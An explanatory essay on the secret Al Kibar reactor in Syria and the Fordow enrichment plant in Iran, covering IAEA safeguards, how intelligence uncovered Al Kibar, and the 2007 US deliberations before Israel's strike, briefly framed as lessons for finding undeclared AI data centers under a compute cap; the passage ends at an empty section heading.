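# Al Kibar and Fordow: two secret nuclear sites found by intelligence, and what they teach about a hidden data center

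## What were Al Kibar and Fordow, and which rules applied?

Al Kibar was a nuclear reactor that Syria built in secret near the Euphrates. Israeli aircraft destroyed it on 6 September 2007, shortly before it could start operating and before anyone had made evidence of it public. Fordow is an underground uranium enrichment plant that Iran was building in secret near the city of Qom when the leaders of the United States, Britain and France exposed it on 25 September 2009. Inspectors, sanctions officials and negotiators dealt with Fordow for almost sixteen years, until Israel and the United States bombed it in June 2025. Foreign intelligence services found both sites before the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, knew about them.

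Both cases came before the IAEA's Board of Governors again on 9 September 2026. The Board decided by consensus that Syria was no longer in breach of its obligations, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board resolves issues over past Syrian nuclear activities*. It voted the same day to report Iran to the UN Security Council, and two months later inspectors still had no access to Fordow.

A similar problem could arise with artificial intelligence. A compute cap is an agreed limit on how much computing a party may use to train an AI model, measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP), or on how many AI chips it may hold or run. A hidden data center is a site that contains AI chips and that a party has not declared, even though such an agreement requires it to. No international compute cap is in force as of late 2026, so no government has yet had to find a hidden data center or decide what to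 do about one.

### Two routes to bomb material

A nuclear weapon needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and producing either is the slowest and most visible part of a weapons program. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, as roughly enough for one bomb.

Plutonium hardly occurs in nature. It forms inside a reactor when uranium-238, the common kind of uranium, absorbs neutrons. A gas-graphite reactor is well suited to making plutonium for bombs. Graphite slows neutrons while absorbing few of them, so the reactor can run on natural uranium and its owner needs no enrichment plant. The operators can also take the fuel out early, before the forms of plutonium that complicate bomb design build up. Before the plutonium can be used in a bomb, a second plant must reprocess the used fuel. Workers behind heavy shielding dissolve the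 fuel in acid and separate the plutonium chemically.

Reactors of this type make a little under one gram of plutonium for each megawatt of heat sustained over a day. The Syrian reactor had an estimated power of 25 megawatts, so running it for 300 days a year would produce roughly 6 or 7 kilograms annually. That is close to the amount the IAEA assumes is needed for one bomb, and enough for more than one if the designer can use less plutonium per bomb. *Al-Kibar (Nuclear)*, a page by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American nonprofit, likewise gives an estimate of one or two weapons a year.

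The other route starts from natural uranium, of which only about 0.7 percent is uranium-235. Most power reactors use fuel with 3 to 5 percent, and weapons use roughly 90 percent. A centrifuge spins uranium hexafluoride gas so fast that the heavier molecules drift towards the wall, leaving the gas nearer the axis slightly richer in uranium-235. Because one machine achieves very little, engineers link many of them in groups called cascades, where each stage feeds the next.

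The separative work unit (SWU) measures the effort. To compute it, engineers assign each batch of uranium a value per kilogram, V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x)), where x is the share of uranium-235. They multiply the value by the mass for the product and for the waste, add the two, and subtract the same quantity for the uranium that went in. For 25 kilograms of uranium-235 at 90 percent enrichment, the formula gives these approximate results:

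| Starting uranium | Uranium-235 left in the waste | Work still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Natural, 0.7% | 0.3% | 5,400 SWU |
| 3.67% | 0.7% | 1,450 SWU |
| 20% | 3.67% | 290 SWU |
| 60% | 20% | 60 SWU |

The work falls so steeply because most of it is removing the bulk of the uranium-238 at the start. A country that holds enough uranium at 3.67 percent, the ceiling Iran accepted in 2015, has already done nearly three quarters of the enrichment work for a bomb. At 60 percent, it has done about 99 percent of that work. The same machines can make reactor fuel or bomb material, and a large power reactor needs more than 100,000 SWU a year. A plant far too small to fuel a power station can therefore be large enough for a weapons program.

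### The two sites

The Syrian reactor stood in Deir ez-Zor province (spelled Dair Alzour in IAEA documents), about 140 kilometers from the Iraqi border. American officials said in 2008 that Syria had built it with North Korean help and that it resembled the Yongbyon reactor that produces North Korea's plutonium. IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011) describes a building with a large part below ground, big enough for a gas-graphite reactor of 25 megawatts or more, with an estimated 843 fuel channels in the core. Pipes could bring cooling water from the river and return it downstream, and the power supply ran underground. The builders had added walls and roof sections that hid the building's shape.

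Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said in September 2026 that the reactor had been almost complete and lacked only fuel, according to The Brussels Times' *Nuclear reactor found in Syria was likely used to produce weapons* (2026). American officials had no evidence of a reprocessing plant in 2008, which, according to NTI, is why they were surer that the building was a reactor than they were of its purpose. Inspectors who visited Syria under a new government in August 2026 established that the previous government had also hidden a fuel fabrication plant and a fuel store, according to ABC News' *UN report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026).

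Fordow lies about 30 kilometers north of Qom, on a former base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, with its centrifuge halls deep inside a mountain. Iran has said it built them so deep because of Israeli threats to bomb its nuclear plants. In its first declaration, Iran described a plant with about 3,000 centrifuges in 16 cascades, for enriching uranium up to 5 percent. When inspectors first visited, in October 2009, construction was well advanced but the centrifuges were not yet in place.

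Iran's first-generation centrifuge delivers somewhat less than one SWU a year, so the planned plant would have had a capacity of 2,000 to 3,000 SWU a year. That would have met a few percent of one power reactor's yearly needs. Based on the figures in the table, the plant could also have enriched enough uranium for a bomb in two to three years starting from natural uranium, or in six to nine months starting from uranium already enriched to 3.67 percent.

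The two sites differed in what an outsider could see. A reactor like Al Kibar needs a tall hall, heavy shielding and a lot of cooling water. A centrifuge plant the size of Fordow uses modest power and fits into tunnels that look, from above, much like those at any other military site.

### What a state must declare, and where inspectors may go

Syria and Iran both belong to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which requires states without nuclear weapons to accept inspection by the IAEA. Each therefore has a safeguards agreement, a treaty with the IAEA under which it must declare all its nuclear material and the facilities that hold or will hold it. The state must also provide the design of each facility so that inspectors can plan their work before any material arrives. A separate rule, Code 3.1, sets when a state must declare a new facility. The modified version requires this as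 soon as the state decides to build. Iran maintained that Fordow fell under an older version, which allowed it to wait until 180 days before nuclear material arrived.

Under this basic agreement, inspectors mostly visit sites the state has declared. They count and weigh material, compare it with the records, take samples, and install seals and cameras. This works well against a state that diverts uranium from a declared plant, but it does little to reveal a plant the state has never declared. The IAEA may request a special inspection at another location, but the state has to let the inspectors in, and North Korea refused such a request in 1993.

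Governments negotiated the Additional Protocol in the 1990s largely to close this gap, after inspectors discovered how much of Iraq's weapons program they had missed. A state that adopts it must declare much more, including uranium mines, workshops that make centrifuge parts, and research that involves no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit these places and every building on a nuclear site, usually with 24 hours' notice and sometimes with two hours' notice. They may also take environmental samples elsewhere to check for undeclared activity. However, they cannot search the country freely. They need a reason to request access to a particular place, and if a site is well hidden, they will not have one until somebody gives them a lead.

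Neither state was applying the protocol when its secret site came to light. Syria under Bashar al-Assad never brought one into force. Iran signed in 2003 and applied the protocol voluntarily until early 2006, then again from 2016 to 2021 under the nuclear deal. Calling a site military does not exempt it from safeguards. Syria argued that it owed no further information on Al Kibar because the site was military, and the IAEA replied that safeguards agreements contain no such limit on access.

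### From an inspector's report to the Security Council

The IAEA has a technical staff, led by a Director General, and a Board of Governors of 35 member states. Inspectors report to the Director General, who reports to the Board. Only the Board can make a non-compliance finding, which is a formal decision, taken by vote, that a state has broken its safeguards agreement. The staff assembles the evidence, but the Board's member governments judge it, and their alliances can influence how they vote.

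IAEA staff do not have to prove a violation beyond all doubt. In its report on Syria, the agency recalled that absolute proof of compliance or of a breach is impossible, and that it must draw reasonable inferences from all the information it has. Its conclusion that the destroyed building was "very likely" a reactor was enough for the Board, which found Syria in breach in June 2011 and reported it to the Security Council.

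Under Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute, the Board "shall" report non-compliance to the Security Council and the UN General Assembly. In practice, the Board decides when to report. It found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025 because Iran had not explained uranium traces at undeclared sites, then postponed the report three times, according to ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026). The Board voted to report Iran in September 2026 by 23 to 3, with Russia, China and Niger against and eight states abstaining, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*.

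Coercion can begin only at the Security Council, where a binding decision takes nine of fifteen votes and no veto from the United States, Britain, France, Russia or China. After the Board reported Iran in 2006, the council ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear work and imposed sanctions when it refused, according to Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). The council took no measures after the Board reported Syria in 2011. Russia and China have condemned the 2026 report on Iran, so new council sanctions look unlikely.

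The IAEA cannot itself force a state to admit inspectors. In November 2026 the four Western powers that had sponsored the resolution again pressed Iran to readmit them. Grossi told the Board that the only inspections in the previous quarter were at the Bushehr power plant, which the strikes had not damaged (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*).

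### Breakout and sneakout

A state under safeguards that wants a bomb can break its limits quickly at declared sites (breakout) or break them at secret ones (sneakout). In a breakout, inspectors are present or nearby, so the state has to finish before other governments can react. Analysts estimate how long a breakout would take by dividing the separative work still needed by the plant's capacity and adding time to set up the cascades. Limiting the number of centrifuges or the stock of enriched uranium lengthens that time. In a sneakout, the state can work slowly, and the outcome depends on whether anyone finds the site.

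Al Kibar was a sneakout attempt because the reactor, the fuel and the plant that made the fuel were all undeclared. Fordow was a possible sneakout site until September 2009. Iran could have supplied it with low-enriched uranium from its declared plant at Natanz, though inspectors might have noticed the loss, or with uranium from another secret source. Once Iran had declared Fordow and inspectors came regularly, the worry shifted to breakout, and it grew as Iran enriched uranium there to 20 percent and later to 60 percent.

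Since June 2025 the distinction has become harder to apply. Before the strikes, Iran held 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent, which the IAEA estimated was enough for ten weapons if enriched further. Inspectors, who used to visit Iranian facilities almost daily, can no longer verify the stock's location or condition, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. If Iran still has the material and can reach it, a secret plant much smaller than Fordow could finish the enrichment. The public record does not establish that such a plant exists.

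### Timeline

| Date | Al Kibar | Fordow |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Construction begins, by later US estimate | |
| 2006 | | Construction under way; Board reports Iran to the Security Council over earlier activities |
| 6 September 2007 | Israel destroys the reactor | |
| April 2008 | United States publishes its evidence | |
| June 2008 | IAEA inspectors visit the site | |
| 21 September 2009 | | Iran informs the IAEA of the plant |
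| 25 September 2009 | | United States, Britain and France expose it |
| June 2011 | Board finds Syria in non-compliance | |
| December 2011 | | Enrichment begins |
| January 2016 | | Nuclear deal takes effect; enrichment at Fordow ends |
| March 2018 | Israel acknowledges the strike | |
| May 2018 | | United States leaves the deal |
| November 2019 | | Enrichment resumes |
| December 2024 | Assad falls | |
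| June 2025 | | Board finds Iran in non-compliance; Israel and the United States bomb the plant |
| 28 February 2026 | | New war begins between Iran and the United States and Israel |
| 9 September 2026 | Board closes the Syrian case | Board reports Iran to the Security Council |
| November 2026 | | Inspectors still have no access |

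## How was the Syrian reactor found, and how certain was the evidence?

American and Israeli intelligence agencies had fragments of information about a Syrian nuclear project for years before they knew what Syria was building. In April 2008, seven months after the strike, senior American officials described their side of the search to reporters. According to the transcript, *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008), North Korean nuclear organizations probably began working with high-level Syrians as early as 1997. Analysts recognized this only after information from 2001 helped them make sense of older reports. Because of who was involved, they judged by 2003 that the contacts were probably nuclear, but they did not know what the project was or where. In 2005 they received indications that it was somewhere in Deir ez-Zor province.

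The US National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, had also picked up messages from that area to North Korea in 2004, but the CIA could not break the code. Michael Hayden, who directed the CIA from 2006 to 2009, recalled this in an interview (Ynetnews, *Ex-CIA director*).

The 2008 briefing may make the early judgments sound firmer than they were. In *The Right Call on the Syrian Threat*, Abrams, Cohen, Edelman and Hannah (2011) recall that Vice President Dick Cheney asked for years about North Korean nuclear officials traveling to Syria, and that analysts acknowledged the reports but had low confidence that any nuclear cooperation existed. All four served in the Bush administration, Hannah as Cheney's national security adviser. They were defending Cheney against his critics, so they had some reason to stress how slow the analysts were.

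Israel came to suspect Syria after an intelligence failure over Libya. In late 2003 Libya admitted to a nuclear weapons program, and Western governments learned that Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer, had sold it the technology. *Outside the Box* (Melman, 2018) reports that Israeli military intelligence, which had missed the sale, searched its old files and found reports that Khan had also visited Syria. The lead was useful even though it pointed to the wrong supplier. *The Destruction of Al Kibar* (Oleson, 2019) recounts that analysts at the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence agency, reported a Syrian nuclear program in February 2004, but their director, Meir Dagan, was skeptical. Two officials told Melman that they realized in late 2004 that something nuclear was happening in Syria. Gabi Ashkenazi, the military chief of staff in 2007, remembered suspicions but no proof.

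Syria had made proof hard to get. Bashar al-Assad believed Israel was listening to every telephone call in the country, so General Muhammad Suleiman, who ran the project, sent his orders by motorcycle courier in wax-sealed envelopes, according to Ynetnews. Suleiman did not tell even the army's chief of staff about the reactor, Ynetnews reported.

### Why satellite images were not enough

After the 2005 indications, American analysts searched satellite images of the region and found a large unidentified building near the Euphrates. The officials at the briefing dated the discovery to 2005 or 2006. Hayden, citing his notes, later said imagery analysts had marked the site as "enigmatic" in 2004. Both dates could be right if someone logged the building before anyone connected it with North Korea.

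The analysts then went through older images, but the only good ones showed a building that already looked finished from outside, with added walls and a roof hiding the outline that resembled the Yongbyon reactor. The building stood in a canyon, and an earth bank blocked the view from below. Analysts could see no large electricity supply, no heavy ventilation and, most importantly, no cooling system, which is one of the clearest external signs of a reactor. The pump house and pipeline that would bring water from the river were among the last things the Syrians built, and were not complete on the outside until early August 2007, a month before the strike.

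Outside experts had the same difficulty. In a podcast by Arms Control Wonk (2018), the arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis recalled that he had only satellite pictures when news of the strike came out, and that he had not thought they were enough.

### Where the photographs came from

The proof came from the computer of Ibrahim Othman, the head of Syria's Atomic Energy Commission. Makovsky (2012), in *The Silent Strike*, reports that Mossad agents entered Othman's home in Vienna in the first days of March 2007, while he was out during a meeting of the IAEA's Board. In less than an hour they copied his files, including about three dozen color photographs, many taken inside the building. Melman also reports that the theft took place in Vienna during an IAEA meeting and gives the number of photographs as 35, but says the agents broke into a hotel room.

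In a competing version, the Mossad got into a Syrian official's laptop in London in 2006 and found construction plans, letters and hundreds of photographs. The National Interest's *Lessons of the Syrian Reactor* attributes this account to Israeli and German press reports. CCDCOE's *Operation Orchard/Outside the Box (2007)*, an entry in a database of cyber operations, describes a similar operation in which the Mossad secretly installed a program on a laptop while its owner was abroad.

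The version set in Vienna in March 2007 is better sourced. Makovsky interviewed about two dozen Israeli and American officials who knew about the affair. Melman wrote after Israel's censor lifted its ban and could name the officials he spoke to, but he credits the break-in story to Makovsky's magazine and so confirms it only in part. The dates of later events also fit. Dagan took the findings to Prime Minister Ehud Olmert on 8 March. Proto Thema's *Israel goes public on 2007 destruction of suspected Syrian reactor, warns region* (2018) quotes an Israeli intelligence report of 30 March that called the site a reactor for producing plutonium. Israel told Washington about the site in April.

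If the Mossad had found the photographs in London in 2006, Israel would have waited months before acting on them. The American officials also spoke of dozens of photographs, not hundreds, though Israel may have shared only some of them. It is still unclear whether the agents entered a home or a hotel room.

### What the photographs showed

Dagan never told Hayden where the pictures came from. The CIA guessed that the Mossad had copied them from a careless scientist's computer, but it could not check how they had reached Israel, so it had to test the pictures themselves.

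Its specialists first looked for signs of forgery. They suspected that someone had altered the lettering on a truck in one photograph, but found the rest authentic, according to Ynetnews. Analysts then matched every window, door and hole in the walls in the ground photographs to satellite images. They traced one ventilation duct from a crawlspace beside the reactor to a window, and saw the same duct coming out of that window in the view from above. These matches established that the equipment in the photographs was inside that building. Imagery analysts at a separate agency, nuclear experts at the Department of Energy and an outside specialist also judged the photographs valid, Makovsky reports.

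Several features identified a gas-graphite reactor:

- The top of the reactor vessel had a pattern of vertical tubes for control rods and for loading fuel, closely resembling the pattern at Yongbyon.
- The vessel was of reinforced concrete with a steel liner, and a network of small water pipes on the liner would protect the concrete from heat.
- Heavily shielded rooms had space for heat exchangers, which would take the heat out of the carbon dioxide coolant.
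- A pool was suitable for holding used fuel.

The photographs also helped analysts interpret what they could see from outside. The pipes from the river ran up the canyon to an underground tank. Analysts found no fuel tanks or turbines, which an oil-fired power station would have needed, and no pipes leading away from the site, which an irrigation or water treatment works would have needed.

Hayden also gave the data to a "red team", analysts assigned to argue against the prevailing view. Hayden's memoir, quoted in Zenko's *Red Teaming Nuclear Intelligence*, says they were told to argue that the building was not a reactor, that it was not meant to make plutonium for a weapon, and that North Korea was not involved. The analysts concluded that if the building was not a nuclear reactor, it must be a fake one. This strongly supported the view that it was a reactor, but neither Hayden's interview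 nor Makovsky's article reports a separate finding on the purpose of the plutonium.

### How much plutonium it could have made

The estimate of 6 or 7 kilograms of plutonium a year comes from multiplying three values:

plutonium per year = thermal power × operating days × grams per megawatt-day

The first value, 25 megawatts, comes from the IAEA and agrees with the American judgment that the reactor was similar in size and capacity to the one at Yongbyon.

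The third follows from basic physics. A megawatt-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁰ joules, and each fission releases about 3.2 × 10⁻¹¹ joules, so a megawatt-day takes about 2.7 × 10²¹ fissions, which split just over one gram of uranium. In a graphite reactor running on natural uranium, roughly 0.85 atoms of plutonium remain in the fuel for each fission, or about 0.9 grams of plutonium per megawatt-day.

The reactor never ran, so we have to assume a number of operating days. At 300 full-power days, it would produce 25 × 300 × 0.9 = 6,750 grams of plutonium, or 6.75 kilograms. At 200 days, which might be more realistic for a first reactor with inexperienced operators, it would produce 4.5 kilograms. To reach the IAEA's 8 kilograms, it would have to run at full power for about 356 days. One weapon a year is therefore a reasonable central estimate. Two would require a larger reactor or much less plutonium per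 bomb.

### Four claims, four levels of confidence

Hayden presented the findings to President George W. Bush in June 2007 as four claims, each with its own level of confidence. The same levels appear in the briefing transcript and in two 2011 Bangor Daily News columns, the journalist Bob Woodward's *The lesson Cheney didn't learn* and Hayden's reply, *The intelligence system got it right on Syria*.

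| Claim | Confidence before the strike | Confidence in April 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| The building was a nuclear reactor | High | High |
| Syria and North Korea had cooperated on nuclear work for about a decade | High | High |
| North Koreans were helping to build this reactor | Medium | Higher |
| The reactor was part of a nuclear weapons program | Low | Low |

The evidence for North Korean help at the site was partly circumstantial. Only North Korea had built this type of reactor in the previous 35 years, but the design descended from a British one that had long been public, as a reporter pointed out at the briefing. American intelligence had reports of North Korean nuclear officials in the region and of a cargo sent from North Korea in 2006, probably to Al Kibar. It also had a photograph of the head of Yongbyon's fuel plant with Othman in Syria, though not at the reactor. Confidence rose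 after the strike, when a high-level North Korean delegation traveled to Syria and North Korean advisers probably helped assess the damage.

An analyst could firmly believe the fourth claim and still give it low confidence. One of the officials at the briefing explained that the confidence levels showed how far a conclusion rested on direct evidence and how far on the analysts' reasoning, not how sure the analysts were. Hayden wrote that he told Bush the reactor was part of a weapons program, and that the CIA could conceive of no other use for it. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2008), issued on the day of the briefing, gave no confidence level and said only that there was good reason to believe the reactor was not for peaceful purposes.

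This way of grading separates evidence from inference, but it can mislead people who take "low confidence" to mean "probably not". Bush took the low-confidence rating as a reason not to attack.

### The missing reprocessing plant

The analysts had not found a reprocessing plant, a source of fuel or any work on a warhead. The lack of a reprocessing plant mattered most, because without one Syria could make plutonium but not extract it. A reporter pointed out that Yongbyon had such a plant beside its reactor. The officials replied that there was none in the Al Kibar region, and one conceded that the project made no sense without one.

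Abrams and colleagues replied that the reactor had no plausible civilian purpose. If Syria had wanted nuclear power, it could have built a plant openly under IAEA inspection. This reactor had no power lines or switching equipment, and it was less suitable for research than facilities Syria already had. Its size also supports the argument, since 25 megawatts of heat would yield only a few megawatts of electricity even with turbines.

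The argument shows that Syria very probably wanted the reactor for its plutonium and not its heat. It does not show that Syria had a plant to separate the plutonium or a team to design a bomb, since a government might build a reactor first and decide on the rest later. It also does not show whose bomb the plutonium was for, though American analysts considered whether the reactor served North Korea and judged that it probably did not. The fourth claim thus combined a well-supported conclusion about the reactor's purpose with a poorly supported one that a wider program existed. In his Ynetnews interview, Hayden separated the two and applied the low confidence level only to the parts he had been unable to find.

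Failing to find those parts was also weak evidence that they did not exist, because the same agencies had taken years to identify a large building above ground. Lewis, in Arms Control Wonk's *Revisiting Bush's Decision on Al Kibar* (2011), could not see why anyone found the missing plants reassuring, since Syria might have hidden them better. He cited a 1978 report by the US General Accounting Office on how quickly and secretly a country might build a reprocessing plant. Abrams and colleagues add that the CIA suspected that three other Syrian sites were connected to the reactor.

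Later findings support Lewis on the fuel. Woodward reported in 2011 that the CIA had seen no means of making it, but IAEA inspectors confirmed a hidden fuel fabrication plant in 2026, according to the Associated Press. American intelligence had therefore missed part of the project. The discovery does not show that a reprocessing plant also existed.

### The effect of Iraq

In 2002 the American intelligence agencies had wrongly concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons program, and the United States had invaded Iraq partly because of that judgment. Hayden called the judgment "a clean swing and a miss" and blamed the agencies, not political pressure.

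That failure shaped the work on Al Kibar. Bush told his intelligence chiefs to be sure and to keep the matter secret. The officials at the briefing said past experience had taught them to insist on separating evidence from assessment. Hayden has said he expected everyone in the room to think of Iraq as he spoke. When he finished, Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice said she wished she had had such intelligence officers a few years earlier.

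It is disputed whether Iraq also made the analysts too cautious. Woodward wrote that Hayden later told others he had deliberately framed his presentation to discourage an attack, because the intelligence was weak. Hayden denied that anyone had shaped the intelligence for that purpose. The 2008 transcript supports his account of what he told Bush, because officials described the same combination of firm belief and low confidence three years before the argument began, but it doesn't show what he intended. The National Interest goes further than Woodward, arguing that after Iraq the intelligence community was unwilling to support another major military operation based mainly on intelligence.

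Abrams and colleagues drew a different lesson from Iraq's history. They recalled that in 1991 the world had badly underestimated how close Saddam Hussein was to a bomb, and that conclusive evidence often arrives too late. By August 2007, American analysts could see no exterior work left to do before Al Kibar could start, and they expected testing to take weeks or months at most. If they had waited until they found a reprocessing plant, the reactor might already have been running.

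## Why did Israel bomb the reactor instead of reporting it?

By June 2007 American and Israeli officials agreed that Syria was building a reactor at Al Kibar and that it might start within months, but they disagreed about what to do. Meir Dagan, the head of the Mossad, had brought the photographs to the White House that spring and said that every Israeli policymaker who had seen the evidence thought the reactor had to go. *Bombing the Syrian Reactor* (Abrams, 2013) describes the visit and the four months of argument that followed. Elliott Abrams handled the Middle East on the National Security Council staff and took the notes at President Bush's meetings on the reactor. He also wanted Israel to bomb it, so his account is not neutral.

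### The options put to President Bush

Stephen Hadley, Bush's national security adviser, had a small group of deputies work out the options. They kept their papers off government computers, Makovsky reports, and a more senior group met in Hadley's office on Tuesday afternoons. Three options remained after the early discussions.

| Option | Who favored it | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| The United States bombs the reactor | Vice President Cheney; Israeli Prime Minister Olmert | It would be a third American war in the region, and the key evidence came from a foreign service |
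| Israel bombs it | Abrams; Cheney as a second choice | Syria might retaliate and start a wider war |
| The United States exposes it and demands that Syria dismantle it, with force as a threat | Secretary of State Rice; Defense Secretary Gates | Syria could stall until the reactor was running |

The officials also considered sabotage, but nobody could see how to get enough explosives to the site without a military attack. According to Abrams, General Peter Pace, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, assured Bush that bombing the reactor would not be much of a military challenge.

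Cheney thought a strike would make earlier American warnings credible, and he also had Iran in mind, according to *Red Light, Green Light*, Doran's review of Yaakov Katz's book on the strike. When North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006, Bush had said he would hold it fully accountable for passing nuclear material to others. Cheney made his case to Bush on 17 June. He recalls in his memoir, as Dawn reported, that Bush then asked whether anyone agreed with the vice president, and nobody raised a hand.

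Because Abrams wanted Israel to act, he did not raise his. Israel had fought an inconclusive war against Hezbollah in Lebanon in 2006, and he thought a successful strike would restore its credibility. He feared that if the United States bombed the reactor instead, Iran and Hamas would conclude that Israel no longer dared to act.

Gates opposed both strikes. He told a colleague, half in jest, that every administration gets one preemptive war against a Muslim country and that this one had already had its war. He also wanted Bush to warn Olmert that an Israeli attack would put Israel's whole relationship with the United States at risk. Abrams never understood why Gates insisted on this so strongly. Gates explained in his memoir, quoted in *Robert Gates on How Israel & Saudi Arabia Pressure US into Wars of Choice*, that the United States was "being held hostage to Israeli decision making". If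 Israel started a war with Syria, American troops in Iraq might face the consequences of a decision their own government had rejected.

Rice had lost confidence in Israel's military judgment during the Lebanon war and feared that a strike would lead to another war, with both Syria and Hezbollah. She was also running talks with North Korea about its nuclear program and preparing a Middle East peace conference. Makovsky takes these reasons partly from her former colleagues. Abrams suspected that she also wanted Israel to feel dependent on the United States so that it would make concessions to the Palestinians. He offers this only as a theory, and her fear of a wider war is enough to explain her position without it.

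Participants' accounts differ on how much support an Israeli strike had. Abrams recalls in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Gates and Netanyahu* that he alone favored one. Gates remembered that several officials, whom he called very pro-Israel, wanted to approve one. Abrams and colleagues wrote in 2011 that some officials favored an American strike and others an Israeli one. These accounts are compatible if Abrams was counting only the people in the president's meetings, since the deputies and Cheney's staff also took part in the debate.

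The CIA's specialists combined the two aims in the slogan "No core, no war", which they later put on a commemorative coin. Arms Control Wonk explains that the slogan meant the reactor must not start and stopping it must not cause a regional war. Nearly everyone in Washington accepted both aims, but they disagreed about which one a diplomatic campaign would endanger.

### What exposing the reactor would have involved

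The deputies planned the diplomatic option in detail. The United States would give its evidence to the IAEA and present it in public to the Board of Governors in Vienna. It would demand immediate inspections and a halt to construction. If Syria refused, the United States would go to the UN Security Council. If the council did nothing, the United States could still use force.

Makovsky describes a somewhat different plan, which Bush announced to his advisers on 12 July. An envoy would take an ultimatum to Assad, and the five permanent members of the Security Council would oversee the dismantling of the reactor. In Doran's account, Rice would fly to Jerusalem and refer the matter to the IAEA and the UN at a joint press conference with Olmert. These may have been parts of one campaign, but their order mattered. If Assad received the ultimatum privately first, he could give up the reactor without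 public humiliation, but he would also be warned before the world saw the evidence.

Exposing the reactor would have had advantages. After Iraq, few governments would accept an American claim about secret weapons without checking it, and inspectors could check this one while the building was still standing. Syria would have had to let them in or explain its refusal. A refusal would have given the United States a public justification for an attack, which it would lack if it bombed without warning. Officials called an unannounced strike the "Tojo option", after the Japanese prime minister at the time of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

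In April 2008, Mohamed ElBaradei, who headed the IAEA, said that the United States should have shared its information in time for inspectors to establish the facts, and that Israel had undermined verification by bombing first. *Syria's Nuclear Transgressions* (Hibbs, 2011) confirms that neither government shared what it knew with the IAEA before the strike.

According to Hibbs, they kept silent because they feared that the IAEA would raise the matter with Syria, which would then head off an attack by declaring the reactor. The rules required Syria to declare it, but the NPT does not forbid gas-graphite reactors, so Syria could have apologized for the delay, admitted inspectors and finished construction. Israel would then have had to bomb a declared site that inspectors were visiting.

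Inspection would have made it hard for Syria to remove plutonium unnoticed, so a declared reactor would have been much less dangerous than a secret one. But a state can leave the NPT on three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and then reprocessed fuel from its own reactor of this type. Syria could have run the reactor under inspection for a few years, built up plutonium in the used fuel, and then left the treaty.

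Cheney and Abrams thought diplomacy would fail even sooner. Cheney asked when the UN had ever forced a rogue state to give up its nuclear program. Abrams expected Russia to protect Syria and ElBaradei to look for a compromise. Both also doubted that force would remain an option, because Assad could move civilians to the site once he knew he had been caught. Abrams imagined a kindergarten next to the reactor, and Hayden made the same point with a day-care center.

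The critics had the stronger case on timing. The reactor might start within weeks or months, but after the IAEA Board reported Iran to the Security Council in February 2006, the Council took until December to impose sanctions. Exposing the reactor could have stopped it in time only if the United States had set its own short deadline and Assad had believed it would attack when the deadline passed. Bush was holding back because the CIA had low confidence that Syria had a weapons program. An ultimatum alone would not have raised that confidence, but a Syrian refusal to admit inspectors would have been new evidence.

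The critics had a weaker case for assuming that Assad would continue anyway. The reactor still had no fuel, and loading it while the world watched would have been a much bolder step than building in secret. Nobody can know whether he would have taken that step, because nobody made the demand.

### Bush's refusal and Olmert's answer

Olmert met Bush in Washington on 19 June and asked him to bomb the reactor, arguing that an American strike would also frighten Iran. Bush replied that Hayden had been unable to find the team that would build a warhead. According to Katz in *Book excerpt*, Olmert answered that such a team might be working inside Syria's secretive Scientific Studies and Research Center, and that Syria did not need a missile anyway. Syrian aircraft could be over Israel within a minute, he said, and if 35 took off together and two carried nuclear bombs, one of those two might get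 through.

On 13 July, Bush telephoned Olmert to say that the United States would not attack and would instead pursue diplomacy, with force held in reserve. He told Olmert that he could not justify attacking a sovereign country unless his intelligence agencies stated that it had a weapons program. In his memoir, *Decision Points*, he writes that bombing without warning or an announced justification would have caused "severe blowback", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Waterboarding and other 'Decision Points' in Bush's war on terror*. He also expected the CIA's low-confidence judgment to leak after an American strike. Abrams accepts that as a reason for the United States not to bomb, but points out that it does not explain why Bush urged Israel not to.

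Olmert rejected the plan at once. According to Abrams, he told Bush that Israel could not live with a Syrian reactor and would act if the United States did not, though it would do nothing hasty. He turned down the visit from Rice. According to Doran, Bush answered, "We will not get in your way."

Accounts of this call differ. Bush writes that Olmert began by asking him to bomb the compound, but Abrams, who was in the Oval Office, does not remember it that way. Olmert had certainly made the request on 19 June, so Bush may have merged two conversations. Abrams told Israeli television that Olmert also said Bush would not want to know where or when Israel would strike, according to The Times of Israel's *Olmert struck Syrian nuclear reactor in 2007 immediately after Bush refused*. Olmert's exact words are uncertain, but the accounts agree that he would not accept diplomacy in place of destroying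 the reactor.

Bush writes that he gave Israel no green light. An Israeli general told Makovsky that Bush gave no red light either, and that Olmert took this as permission. Bush's conduct supports the general's reading. He could have prevented a surprise attack by presenting the evidence in Vienna, as he had just decided to do. Instead he dropped the diplomatic plan, ordered his staff to stay silent and let intelligence cooperation with Israel continue. Gates writes that the promise of silence made him furious because he understood that it cleared the way for an Israeli attack. Abrams wondered whether Bush had wanted this outcome all along, but Bush never told him so.

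### Why Israel thought it had a deadline

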